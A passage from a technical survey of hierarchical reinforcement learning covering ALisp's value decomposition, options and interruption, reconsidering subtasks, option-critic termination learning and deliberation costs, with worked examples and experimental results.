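An agent can also learn the missing values from experience. Parr and Russell had taken a step in this direction with hierarchical abstract machines, in which the programmer writes a partial policy as a set of small programs, or machines. Each machine has four kinds of states. An action state acts in the environment, a call state runs another machine, a stop state returns to the caller, and a choice state leaves the next step open. For example, a machine could repeatedly choose between moving right and moving down. The agent learns only what to do at the choice states.

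Dietterich notes that Parr proved the learning algorithm for these machines converges to a hierarchically optimal policy. The agent compares choices by the return for the whole task, so the value of a choice inside a subroutine includes the reward received after the subroutine ends. But the algorithm has to flatten the hierarchy into one large problem, so it loses the separate parts that MAXQ stores compactly.

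Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recovered much of that saving while keeping hierarchical optimality. Their language, ALisp, is the programming language Lisp with added commands for leaving choices open. The agent's value for a choice $u$ has three parts:

$$Q(\omega,u) = Q_r(\omega,u) + Q_c(\omega,u) + Q_e(\omega,u)$$

Here $\omega$ is the state of the environment together with the state of the program, including which subroutines are running. $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ correspond to the child's value and the completion value in MAXQ. $Q_e$ is the reward expected after the subroutine has ended, which MAXQ leaves out of the subtask's values. In the fourth row of the maze table the parts are:

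| First move | $Q_r$ | $Q_c$ | $Q_e$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the upper door | −1 | −3 | −2 | −6 |
| Towards the lower door | −1 | −1 | −6 | −8 |

The lower door's value is 2 higher than the upper door's without $Q_e$, but 2 lower once $Q_e$ is included. The agent learns $Q_e$ from task reward, so the programmer doesn't have to guess it. If the goal moves, $Q_e$ changes with further experience and Exit changes its choice of door. By the three tests, Exit's values are no longer decoupled.

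Andre and Russell tested ALisp on two variants of Dietterich's taxi task and reported that it learned better policies faster and transferred learned skills between problems.

### What the extra term costs

$Q_r$ and $Q_c$ concern only what happens inside a subroutine, so they depend on a few of the variables that describe the world. $Q_e$ concerns everything afterwards. When a taxi is driving to a passenger, $Q_e$ includes the fare for that passenger and for every later one. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012, dating from 2006) point out in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* that the number of $Q_e$ values to learn can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A navigation skill that stores $Q_e$ also can't be reused unchanged in another task, because $Q_e$ includes the old task's rewards.

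The agent can sometimes drop the $Q_e$ term. In the original taxi task, Navigate always ends with the taxi at its target and everything else unchanged, so $Q_e$ is the same for every move and can't affect the choice. This no longer holds if the taxi has a fuel tank, because the route affects how much fuel is left.

Marthi and colleagues reduce the cost by splitting $Q_e$ into two parts:

$$Q_e(\omega,u) = \sum_{\omega'} P_e(\omega' \mid \omega,u)\, V(\omega')$$

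$P_e$ is the probability that the subroutine will end in state $\omega'$ after choice $u$, and $V(\omega')$ is the value of ending there. The agent computes $V$ from the parent's values and passes it down each time the parent calls the subroutine. In the maze, Root would pass Exit the values −2 and −6, which Dietterich's programmer had to guess.

They compared three learners in a taxi world with 36 squares and two passengers, who differed in how generously they paid. One learner was recursively optimal and ignored $Q_e$, one learned $Q_e$ directly, and one learned $P_e$ and computed $Q_e$ from it. On average over ten runs, the recursively optimal learner ended slightly worse than the others. It was too willing to take generous passengers to remote places, because the drive back came after the subroutine for serving the passenger had ended. The learner that used $P_e$ did slightly better than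 the one that learned $Q_e$ directly.

The loss in that experiment was small, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect Dietterich describes than for its importance. The loss depends on how much the endings differ, and it would have been larger in a world where remote places were worse to end in.

Ignoring variables that a subroutine can't affect also speeds up learning. Marthi and colleagues added a toll that depended on traffic, which changed each time the taxi served a passenger. A learner that predicted the traffic at the end of each trip had difficulty learning which passenger to choose. The choice of passenger didn't affect traffic, and when the learner was allowed to ignore traffic, it learned as quickly as in the world without tolls.

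Marthi and colleagues show a limit to this saving with a further case, in which traffic changes at every step and the taxi must choose between a slow, safe road and a fast road past cliffs. Traffic doesn't slow the taxi down. It matters only after the drive, when a toll applies if traffic has reached a certain level. If traffic is rising towards that level, the fast road becomes worth the risk, so the best route depends on traffic. They found no way to handle this exactly and keep the stored values compact, and propose approximating it with a few typical situations, such as being in a hurry or not.

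### Perfect skills that lose half the reward

A hierarchically optimal policy is only as good as its hierarchy allows. In *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Chua, Lei and Lee (2021) construct a task in which an agent has a perfect skill for every subgoal but still falls short of the optimal return by an amount proportional to the length of the task.

The task lasts $H$ steps and takes place in a room with one exit on the left and one on the right. The agent has a skill for each exit that always reaches it in exactly $H/2$ steps. The room also contains a state that leads at random to one of the exits, and the agent can reach an exit through it in only two steps. Both exits are equally valuable, so the best policy goes through the random state and earns $H$ minus a constant. An agent that has to commit to one of the two skills earns $H/2$, which is nearly 50 less than the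 best policy when $H$ is 100.

Neither skill uses the gamble, because each skill aims at one particular exit and the gamble may lead to the other. Each skill is the best policy for its subgoal, so more training would not change it. An upper policy with accurate option values would not help either, since both options are worth $H/2$. The loss comes from the choice of subgoals, because the task is to reach either exit and no skill has that as its subgoal.

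Chua and colleagues also give conditions that keep the loss small. For perfect skills, and when the best policy never needs more than $H_{\text{eff}}$ exits, the loss per episode is at most a constant times

$$\left[\gamma H_{\text{eff}} + \beta(1+\gamma)\sqrt{H_{\text{eff}}}\right] W$$

Here $\gamma$ is the extra time the best skill takes on average compared with the fastest possible arrival, divided by that fastest time. It is not the discount factor. $\beta$ measures how much the skill's arrival time varies, and $W$ is the largest number of steps that any subgoal needs with luck. If moves inside each room are deterministic, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and the loss are all 0. In the construction with $H = 100$, the skill takes 50 steps and the lucky route takes 2, so $\gamma = (50 - 2)/2 = 24$.

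Dietterich's maze is also deterministic, yet a recursively optimal policy takes more moves than necessary there. The difference is that Chua and colleagues let the upper policy choose the exit using the task reward, whereas in the maze the Exit subtask makes that choice by itself.

### When ignoring what comes next is worth it

Recursive optimality keeps subtasks context-free, so the same Exit policy can be reused for any goal in the right room and in any other task that contains the left room.

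In an undiscounted task where every ending of a subtask has a pseudo-reward of 0, the subtask's policy collects at least as much reward before it ends as any other policy would. Another policy can therefore do better only by reaching a better ending, so the loss from each call can't exceed the difference in value between the best and worst endings. In the maze that difference is 4, which is also the worst loss in the table.

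A context-free subtask therefore loses little reward when its endings are about equally good, but can lose much more when they are not. The programmer has to know roughly which case applies when dividing the task into subtasks. In the maze the doors differ in value, and separate subtasks for the two doors would let Root choose the right one. In the construction by Chua and colleagues the exits are equally valuable, and separate skills for them cause the loss, whereas a single subtask that could end at either exit would take the gamble.

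The benefit of knowing the hierarchy can be much larger than the loss. Chua and colleagues also describe a task in which the agent has to find one slightly better leaf in a branching tree of depth $W$ before it can try the exits. An agent that has learned the hierarchy from earlier tasks already knows the leaf. In the worst case, any learner without that knowledge has a larger total shortfall over many episodes, by a factor that grows as $2^{W/2}$, which is 1,024 for a tree of depth 20.

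Hengst, in *Variable Resolution Hierarchical RL*, takes the same side for practical reasons, arguing that savings in time and memory may make up for a result that is less than hierarchically optimal. Klissarov and colleagues compare the choice to programming. Someone with unlimited time and only one program to write might do best in assembly language, which gives full control over the machine, but most programmers accept slower programs in return for reusable parts. To illustrate the drawback, they describe a robot whose ready-made skill for opening doors may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

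## Options, termination and interruption

A skill for opening doors is also one of the examples Sutton and colleagues give when they define an option. In symbols, an option is $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

- $I$ is the starting set, the states in which the agent may begin the option. For the door skill, these are the states where a door is present.
- $\pi$ is the option's own policy. Here it reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it.
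- $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in state $s$. Here it is 1 once the door is open.

The upper policy, written $\mu$, picks an option whose starting set includes the current state. The option then runs one step at a time:

1. The option's policy chooses an action.
2. The environment moves to a new state $s$.
3. The option ends with probability $\beta(s)$. If it ends, the upper policy chooses again. If not, the option's policy chooses the next action.

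A single action counts as an option that always ends after one step, so the upper policy can compare single actions directly with longer options. Termination can also depend on what has happened since the option began. For example, an option can time out after 20 steps, which limits how long the agent pursues a subgoal it can't reach.

### Option values and subgoal values

If option $o$ starts in state $s$, lasts $k$ steps and ends in state $s'$, its value is

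$$Q^\mu(s,o) = E\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k V^\mu(s')\right]$$

$V^\mu(s')$ is the expected return from choosing again in $s'$, and it too contains only task reward.

In the four-room grid, the task reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose for now that every move goes in the intended direction, although a third of them don't in the original grid. A cell $d$ moves from the goal is then worth $0.9^d$. If the agent is three moves from a hallway and the goal is five moves beyond it, the option of going to that hallway is worth $0.9^8$, about 0.43.

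The option also needs a policy that gets the agent to the hallway, and Sutton and colleagues show how an agent can learn one. The designer gives each ending state a subgoal value $g(s)$. For a hallway option, $g$ is 1 in the target hallway and 0 in the other hallway and everywhere else outside the room. The option's policy then learns to maximise

$$V_g(s) = E\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k g(s')\right]$$

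This is the option value with $V^\mu(s')$ replaced by a number that the designer chose. Moving the goal therefore changes one value and leaves the other alone:

| Task | Option value | Subgoal value |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 5 moves beyond the hallway | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Goal 12 moves beyond the hallway | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| No goal | 0 | 0.73 |

The subgoal value includes task rewards received while the option runs, and is independent only of what happens after it ends. Suppose the second move of the three-move route now crosses a puddle with a task reward of −0.5. The route's subgoal value is then $-0.45 + 0.73 = 0.28$, while that of a dry five-move route is $0.9^5 = 0.59$, so the option's policy learns to go round the puddle. MAXQ's inside values work in the same way.

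Sutton and colleagues trained all eight hallway options in a grid with no goal or task reward. The agent moved at random, and the learned subgoal values came close to their ideal values. The agent could therefore become good at reaching hallways before it had a task. In another experiment, they placed the goal in a hallway and had the agent learn option values. It again moved at random and never ran an option. After each move, it updated the value of every option that would have made the same move, and these values also approached the correct ones.

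Subgoal pseudo-rewards don't determine which subgoals to use. If the designer picks a useless hallway as a subgoal, the option will learn to reach it just as well as a useful one. The option values reflect the wasted time, so the upper policy can choose another option.

### Leaving an option early

An upper policy with accurate values can still lose reward if it has to wait for each option to end. Suppose a room has two hallways, A and B. The goal is six moves beyond A and five moves beyond B. The agent starts three moves from A and five from B, so it sets off for A. Then two moves in a row go wrong and carry it towards B. The values below leave out the chance of further slips.

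| | Moves to A | Moves to B | Value of going to A | Value of going to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 5 | 0.387 | 0.349 |
| After one slip | 4 | 4 | 0.349 | 0.387 |
| After two slips | 5 | 3 | 0.314 | 0.430 |

After one slip, B is the better choice, but an agent that runs each option to its end keeps going to A. This persistence comes from commitment to the option, since a copy of the agent that started in the same cell with no option running would go to B.

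Sutton and colleagues suggest that the agent compare two numbers at every step. $Q^\mu(s,o)$ is the value of continuing with the current option, and $V^\mu(s)$ is the value of choosing again. If choosing again is worth more, the agent leaves the option. They prove that this never lowers the agent's return:

- Take any upper policy $\mu$ and any set of options.
- Make a copy of each option that is the same except that it may also end in any state $s$ where $Q^\mu(s,o) < V^\mu(s)$.
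- Let $\mu'$ choose among the copies exactly as $\mu$ chose among the originals.
- Then $V^{\mu'}(s) \ge V^\mu(s)$ in every state. The new value is strictly higher in any state from which the agent has some chance of reaching a point where it interrupts.

The proof adds interruptions one option at a time. First, let the agent interrupt only during its first option and follow $\mu$ with the original options afterwards. If it never reaches a state where it would interrupt, nothing changes. If it does, its expected return from that point rises from $Q^\mu(s,o)$ to $V^\mu(s)$. Its overall expected return is therefore at least as high as before. The same argument applies to each later option in turn. In the limit the agent can interrupt every option, which is what $\mu'$ does.

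The agent doesn't have to interrupt an option in every state where it could, so it needs accurate option values only in the states where it does. Interruption adds little computation, because the agent already has the option values and only has to compare them. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) extends interruption to tasks that never end, in which the agent maximises its average reward per step.

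### What running to the end costs

Sutton and colleagues tested interruption on a navigation task in a continuous two-dimensional space. Each move covers a distance of 0.01 and gives a reward of −1, so the agent tries to reach the goal in as few moves as possible. Each of its seven options takes it straight to a landmark from anywhere within a certain distance of that landmark. One landmark is at the goal.

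| Agent | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| Runs each option to its landmark | 600 |
| Same option values, with interruption | 474 |
| Best possible route using single moves | 425 |

Without interruption, the agent touches every landmark on its route, whereas an agent that can interrupt its options turns towards the next landmark as soon as going there directly is shorter. The agent without interruption loses 175 steps, 126 of them because it follows each option until it terminates. The other 49 come from the options themselves, because even the interrupting agent always heads straight for a landmark.

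In another test, the agent pushes a mass along a line and has to bring it from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option takes the mass from 0 to 1, and the other takes it from anywhere beyond 0.5 to 2. Both end only when the mass is at its target and has almost stopped. An agent that runs the first option to its end takes over 200 steps, because it has to brake at 1, which the subgoal requires but the task does not, and then speed up again. An agent that can interrupt the first option can switch to the second any time after the mass passes 0.5, and it takes 121 steps.

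The subgoal can also become less useful while the agent is on its way. *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions* (Sutton, Singh and colleagues) simulates a plane that flies out to observe several sites and has to return to base before it runs out of fuel. The weather at each site changes at random, and the plane earns a reward for a site only if the sky there is clear when it arrives. Planning every small movement would mean evaluating about 24.3 billion state-action pairs, but options that fly to a site or back to base reduce the number to 874,800.

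Averaged over 100 simulated missions, interrupting flights earned significantly more than flying each one to its end. The worst of the three methods compared was a planner that found the best tour by assuming the weather would stay as it was. Although it replanned whenever the weather changed, its estimates were wrong because they ignored future changes. The agent that flew every option to its end had allowed for those changes when choosing its options.

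Interruption therefore depends on the values the agent compares. If those values are out of date, like the 9 in the hall after someone emptied the room, the agent won't leave its option. The values don't always have to be precise, however. In preliminary trials of the flight task, Sutton and colleagues got results with a crudely learned estimate of the option values that were very close to those with exact values.

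### Ending a subtask and reconsidering it

The option values that the agent compares describe what happens if it runs every option to its end. An agent that can switch at any step may be able to do better with a different choice of options. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measure this effect by separating two rules that most hierarchical agents combine:

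- The ending rule determines when a subtask is over. It sets the period over which the subtask collects reward, and so what its policy learns to do.
- The reconsidering rule determines when the agent may choose a different subtask.

In most designs, the agent reconsiders its choice of subtask only when the current subtask ends. Liu and Jing keep the termination rule but let the agent reconsider at every step. The subtask's policy still learns to reach the same subgoal, but the agent can switch to another subtask before reaching it.

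A subtask also receives an exit reward when it ends. In many option methods, this is the upper policy's value for the state where the option ended, so the option's policy learns from later task reward. In a goal-reaching subtask, the exit reward is usually zero, and the subtask's policy doesn't depend on how valuable the final state is for the task. The reconsidering rule doesn't change either kind of exit reward, so an agent that reconsiders at every step can still have decoupled subtasks.

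Liu and Jing use a small grid to show what is lost by committing to a subgoal. Two corridors lead round an obstacle from a start near the bottom right to a goal in the top left corner. The left route takes 12 moves and the right takes 14. Each move gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. The upper policy picks a subgoal exactly five moves away, which always leaves two choices, and the lower policy takes the shortest route to it.

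Two corners have a random effect. When the agent steps into the bottom left corner, half the time it jumps two cells closer to the goal. When it steps into the bottom right corner, half the time it jumps to the top right corner, which is five moves from the goal. The start is one move from the bottom right corner.

The table shows the expected return of the best upper policy for each way of running subtasks, and what happens when the agent runs them the other way.

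| The upper policy's training assumed that the agent | Runs each subtask to its end | Reconsiders at every step |
|---|---|---|
| runs each subtask to its end | −12 | −11 |
| reconsiders at every step | −14 | −8 |

The upper policy trained with options that run to the end goes left. Its first subgoal is the cell just past the bottom left corner. If the agent jumps, it lands one cell beyond this subgoal and walks back, so the trip takes 12 moves with or without the jump. If the same agent can change subgoals early, it picks a new one after the jump and continues towards the goal. The trip then takes 10 moves with the jump and 12 without it, or 11 on average.

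The policy trained for reconsidering goes right. The agent steps into the bottom right corner, and if it doesn't jump, it steps out and back in until it does. This takes two extra moves on average, so the whole trip averages $1 + 2 + 5 = 8$ moves. The same agent does worst of all if it has to run subtasks to their ends. Even if it jumps to within five moves of the goal, it then walks four cells back to a subgoal halfway along the corridor. The trip takes 14 moves with or without the jump.

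Liu and Jing divide the total loss of 4 into two parts. The execution loss is 1, the difference between −12 and −11, and the agent recovers it by reconsidering with the policy it already has. The policy loss is 3, the difference between −11 and −8, and recovering it requires retraining the upper policy. They prove that in any two-level hierarchy the four returns come in the order seen here (−8, −11, −12, −14), with ties allowed, if each upper policy is optimal for its way of running subtasks.

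The policy loss comes from how the upper policy learns its values. An agent that runs subtasks to their ends updates the value of option $o$ with the rule

$$V(s,o) \leftarrow r + \gamma\left[(1-\beta_o(s'))\,V(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\max_{o'} V(s',o')\right]$$

An agent that learns to reconsider uses

$$V(s,o) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{o'} V(s',o')$$

After a jump to the top right corner, the subtask hasn't ended, so $\beta_o(s')$ is 0. The first rule uses the value of walking back to the subgoal and starting again from there, which is −13. The second uses the value of the best new choice, which is −5. Under the first rule, going right from the start is worth −14, so the agent learns to go left and never uses the jump that would save it the most time.

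### Tests on trained agents

Liu and Jing tested execution loss on HAC, a method in which an upper policy sets subgoals for a goal-conditioned lower policy. They trained each agent as usual, then deployed the same policies twice, once running each subgoal to its end and once reconsidering at every step. In AntReacher, a simulated four-legged robot walks to a random place on a map. The randomised version adds, only during deployment, a 10% chance every 10 steps that the robot jumps to a random place. The table shows success rates averaged over ten training runs.

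| Task | Runs to the end | Reconsiders every step |
|---|---|---|
| AntReacher with random jumps | 49.1% | 72.1% |
| AntReacher | 91.7% | 94.0% |
| AntFourrooms, a maze for the same robot | 69.1% | 71.3% |
| UR5, a robot arm | 73.1% | 76.3% |

The gain is 23 percentage points with random jumps and 2 to 3 points without them. The standard deviations between runs in the two lower rows are 4 to 6 points, so those gains could be partly due to chance. The benefit of reconsidering therefore seems to depend on how often events occur that the upper policy couldn't predict. The random jumps are close to the worst case for an agent that can't reconsider.

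Part of the gain may come from making up for a weak lower policy. In one run that Liu and Jing describe, the robot jumped at step 10 and hardly moved until step 23. They suggest that the jump left it so far from its subgoal that the lower policy couldn't find useful actions. Reconsidering gave the robot a subgoal that it could pursue. The agent in the grid could already walk efficiently to its subgoal, but the subgoal was outdated.

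They measured both losses in the four-room grid with Option-Critic, a method that learns the options' policies and termination conditions from the task reward. In one set of tests, moves sometimes slipped to a neighbouring cell, and in the other, the agent sometimes teleported to a random cell. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal when the probability of a slip or teleport was 1/3.

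| Test | Runs to the end | Reconsiders | Trained to reconsider, and does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, 4 options | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slips, 8 options | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Teleports, 4 options | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Teleports, 8 options | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

The three columns were in the same order in all twelve combinations of event, probability and number of options tested. Some of the averages are unreliable, because the standard deviation for four options with slips was 38.8 in the first column and 35.1 in the second. With four options, training to reconsider saved more steps as teleports became more common, from 18.6 at a probability of 1/6 to 48.5 at 1/2. The results were less regular with slips.

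A simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, also trained for an extra million steps from the same checkpoint with and without reconsidering. Average return rose by 0.5% with two options and by 7.4% with eight. Both gains are small compared with the differences between the 50 runs.

### Why the agent should commit while it learns

Letting the agent reconsider its choice of option at every step from the start of training gave worse results in the four-room grid than the other methods. Liu and Jing say this happened because the agent explores less when it doesn't commit to a subtask, and because frequent switching spoils the data that the subtasks learn from. For example, if the upper policy switches away from a hallway option after one move, another option chooses the next moves. The first option rarely reaches its own ending, so it gets little experience of what that ending is worth.

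The agents in the last column of the table above avoid this problem. They run every option to its end while collecting experience, but learn the upper values with the second update rule, as if they could reconsider at every step. After training, they do reconsider at every step, so persistence affects how they explore but not their final behavior.

Liu and Jing also tried training in two stages. The agent first learns as usual, then keeps its options fixed and trains the upper policy while reconsidering at every step. In all twelve settings, this was better than reconsidering without new training, but it usually took more steps than the method in the table. They think the new upper policy uses options in states where those options had little practice.

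Reconsidering a subgoal partway through may not help an agent whose upper policy is still far from optimal. The proof that it helps assumes that the upper policy is optimal for the way it was trained, and Liu and Jing warn that other algorithms could get worse. Some agents also pursue each subgoal for a fixed number of steps and learn only the value of the whole stretch, so they can't compare continuing with switching partway through. Liu and Jing suggest making the elapsed time part of the subgoal, so that the agent learns a value for each point along the way.

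### When reconsidering harms the parent task

With two levels, reconsidering at every step is the best way to run a hierarchy whose upper policy is optimal for the way it was trained. With more levels, Liu and Jing prove this only when each task can itself call everything that the subtasks below it can call. They give a counterexample in which this condition fails and reconsidering lowers the value of the parent task.

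This can happen in a version of the taxi problem where Root can call only Get and Put, and Get can call Highway or Backstreets to drive to the passenger. Suppose Get chose Highway, but traffic has since slowed and the back streets would now be quicker. Taking them would leave the taxi in a long queue after the pickup, but Get's values don't include the queue because it comes after Get ends.

| Next step | Value to Get | Value to Root |
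|---|---|---|
| Continue on the highway | 3 | 10 |
| Switch to the back streets | 5 | 6 |

If the taxi runs each subtask to its end, it stays on the highway, and Root's value is 10. If it reconsiders at every step, Root has to choose again. Root can't call Put without a passenger, so it calls Get, which now picks Backstreets. Root's value drops to 6, even though Get was its best available choice. If Root could call Highway directly, as the condition requires, it would, and its value would stay at 10.

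The interruption rule of Sutton and colleagues avoids this loss because it compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again before switching. On the highway, continuing with Get is worth 10 to Root and choosing again is worth 6, so Root wouldn't interrupt. Liu and Jing prove a similar result for any number of levels. Changing the reconsidering rule in a state can't harm a task if the change doesn't lower that task's value there. To use this result, the agent has to know what continuing is worth to the parent, which depends on what the lower levels are currently doing.

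Reconsidering can help even when the condition isn't met. In Dietterich's taxi task, Root couldn't call Navigate or make single moves itself, so the hierarchy didn't meet the condition. Choosing again after every move still raised the taxi's performance to that of the best policy for the task. Navigate took the shortest route to its destination, which was also the best route for the whole task.

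## Deliberation cost and learned commitment

A designer wrote the ending rules for most of the options described so far. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, let the agent learn the options' ending probabilities from the task reward, together with the options' policies and the upper policy. The method uses no subgoals or pseudo-rewards, and the designer chooses only the number of options.

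In this design, an option's policy learns from the return of the whole task, including rewards received after the option ends. The option's values therefore depend on the task reward, and any tendency to keep following the option has to come from its termination probabilities.

### Learning when to end

When the agent arrives in state $s'$ while running option $o$, the value of arriving is an average of continuing and choosing afresh, weighted by the ending probability $\beta_o(s')$:

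$$U(o,s') = (1-\beta_o(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s') = Q(s',o) - \beta_o(s')\,A(s',o)$$

Here $A(s',o) = Q(s',o) - V(s')$ is the advantage of continuing. When it is negative, a higher ending probability increases the value of arriving. In the room with two hallways, continuing to A after one slip was worth 0.349 and choosing afresh was worth 0.387, so the advantage was −0.038. The value of arriving is 0.357 with an ending probability of 0.2 and 0.387 with a probability of 1.

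The ending probabilities depend on adjustable parameters $\vartheta$, such as the weights of a neural network. After each step the agent changes them by

$$\vartheta \leftarrow \vartheta - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\,A(s',o)$$

Bacon and colleagues derive this rule by differentiating the option values. Changing an ending probability affects the value of the present arrival and of every later one, so the derivative has the same recursive form as a value function, with $-\frac{\partial \beta}{\partial \vartheta}A$ in place of the reward. Summing these terms over all the states and options the agent visits, with later ones discounted, gives the gradient of the task return.

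The rule makes the same comparison as interruption, but option-critic stores the outcome as a probability.

### Why learned options shrink

If the upper policy always picks the option with the highest value, then $V(s) = \max_{o'} Q(s,o')$. This maximum includes the current option's value, so the current option's advantage is at most zero. The update can therefore raise the option's termination probability but never lower it.

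Errors in the value estimates are enough to raise the probability that an option ends. Suppose two options are both worth 10 in some state, but the agent's estimates are off by 0.2 in either direction. The ending probability is a sigmoid function of one parameter, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and it starts at 0.5 with $\alpha = 1$.

| Visit | Estimate for current option | Estimate for other option | Advantage | Ending probability afterwards |
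|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 10.2 | −0.4 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 0 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 10.2 | −0.4 | 0.550 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 0 | 0.550 |

The errors cancel out over the four visits, but the probability still rises. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, say this kind of noise is part of the reason learned options collapse to single actions late in training.

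An upper policy that sometimes picks at random changes this only slightly. If it picks at random 10% of the time and the two options have values of 10 and 9.8, the average value of choosing again is 9.99. The better option has an advantage of 0.01 and the worse one −0.19, so the push towards ending the worse option is 19 times as strong as the push towards staying in the better one.

Bacon and colleagues expected options to shrink, because single actions can solve any task and the task reward gives no credit for running an option longer. *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) describes a second form of collapse, in which the upper policy comes to use only one option.

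An agent whose options end at every step has no persistence at all, even if its upper policy keeps picking the same option.

### Charging for each decision

For their Atari experiments, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage in the update so that an option slightly worse than the best would still continue. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2018) justified this correction in *When Waiting Is Not an Option*. Choosing an option takes more computation than following one already chosen, so an agent with limited resources should choose less often. They impose a deliberation cost $\eta$ on the agent whenever an option ends, even if the upper policy picks the same option again.

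Longer options spread the charge over more steps. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ at each step, its expected discounted length is $1/(1-\gamma\kappa)$ and the charge per step is $(1-\gamma\kappa)\eta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.9$, the discounted length is about 9 steps and the charge per step is $0.109\eta$, compared with $\eta$ for an option that always ends after one step.

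Harb and colleagues start from a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises its return $Q$ while keeping the expected total of charges, $D$, below a limit. That is expensive to solve and needs a model of the environment, so they maximise $Q - \eta D$ instead. Ending an option is now worth $V - \eta$, and the value of arriving becomes

$$U^c(o,s') = (1-\beta)\,Q^c(s',o) + \beta\left(V^c(s') - \eta\right) = Q^c(s',o) - \beta\left(A^c(s',o) + \eta\right)$$

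The superscript $c$ marks values from which the agent has subtracted the charges. Differentiating as before gives

$$\vartheta \leftarrow \vartheta - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\left(A^c(s',o) + \eta\right)$$

The charge therefore acts as a margin that another option has to beat. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and, for now, that the values contain no later charges:

| Current option | Best option | Advantage | Advantage plus margin | Ending probability |
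|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 10.0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | falls |
| 9.8 | 10.6 | −0.8 | −0.3 | rises |

The agent learns to keep the current option when the alternative is worth 10.0, giving up 0.2 of return, and to switch when the alternative is worth 10.6. In the earlier table of noisy estimates, the same margin would lower the probability of ending the option from 0.5 to 0.43 over the four visits.

The commitment a margin produces depends on the size of the task reward. If all rewards were ten times larger, the options worth 9.8 and 10.0 would be worth 98 and 100, and the agent would switch. Commitment also varies within a task. In the four-room grid with $\gamma = 0.9$, a detour of four moves lowers the discounted return by 0.20 when the goal is five moves away and by 0.04 when it is twenty moves away. With a margin of 0.05, the agent would abandon the detour near the goal and complete it far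 from the goal.

### How far ahead the charges count

Harb and colleagues give the charges their own discount factor, $\tau$. With $\tau = \gamma$, the agent discounts future charges at the same rate as future reward. With $\tau = 0$, it counts only the charge for ending the option now, and the update uses the ordinary advantage $A$ in place of $A^c$. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives the same kind of margin that Bacon and colleagues added by hand.

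The choice of $\tau$ can reverse a decision. Both rows below again use a margin of 0.5 and ignore the small effect of $\gamma$. In the first row, the current option will lead to two more choices before the task ends, while the alternative runs to the end. In the second row, the two options are swapped.

| Task values (current, alternative) | Decision with $\tau = 0$ | Values minus later charges | Decision with $\tau = \gamma$ |
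|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8, 10.0 | stay | 8.8, 10.0 | leave |
| 9.8, 10.6 | leave | 9.8, 9.6 | stay |

With $\tau = 0$, an agent doesn't account for the possibility that one switch now could avoid two later, but its option values remain estimates of task reward alone. With $\tau = \gamma$, the option values include future deliberation costs, so the upper policy prefers options that lead to fewer choices, even when no option is already running. Dietterich kept pseudo-reward out of the values that parent tasks use, whereas designers who set $\tau = \gamma$ deliberately include an internal cost in them. Harb and colleagues add that long sums of deliberation costs are harder to predict, so $\tau$ should suit the capacity of the agent's network.

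### The Atari results of 2017

Harb and colleagues tested the deliberation cost on four Atari 2600 games. Sixteen copies of the agent played in parallel, seeing the screen as greyscale images. The upper policy picked an option at random 10% of the time. The table shows final scores averaged over five runs and rounded to whole points.

| Discount on the cost | Cost $\eta$ | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
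|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 0 | 503 | 7,543 | 366 | 12,254 |
| $\tau = 0$ | 0.010 | 830 | 6,170 | 399 | 25,310 |
| $\tau = 0$ | 0.020 | 799 | 7,799 | 390 | 22,692 |
| $\tau = 0$ | 0.030 | 808 | 4,986 | 382 | 20,766 |
| $\tau = \gamma$ | 0.005 | 776 | 5,327 | 386 | 10,753 |
| $\tau = \gamma$ | 0.010 | 809 | 6,851 | 396 | 26,911 |
| $\tau = \gamma$ | 0.015 | 810 | 5,830 | 373 | 24,737 |
| $\tau = \gamma$ | 0.020 | 742 | 6,335 | 384 | 28,844 |
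| $\tau = \gamma$ | 0.025 | 780 | 4,798 | 378 | 24,974 |
| $\tau = \gamma$ | 0.030 | 765 | 4,840 | 377 | 19,849 |

Every cost setting raised the Amidar score by roughly half or more, and all but one raised the Hero score. The gains in Breakout were between 2% and 9%. In Asterix, eight of the nine settings scored below the agent with no cost. Neither discount was clearly better.

The cost had a clearer effect on when options ended. Without it, the termination probability quickly rose to 100%, and every option lasted one step. Higher costs lowered this probability by amounts that varied between games. In Amidar, where the player moves along a grid of paths, options trained with the cost ended mostly at intersections, where the player has to pick a direction.

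A comparison of the preprint with the published version shows that the scores are noisy. In the preprint of *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017), the agent with no deliberation cost scored only 1,950 points in Asterix, and eight of the nine cost settings beat it. That result reversed in the published version, which reports five-run averages. The published table gives no measure of spread, so the experiments are much stronger evidence that the cost lengthens options than that it raises scores.

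### Training endings on something else

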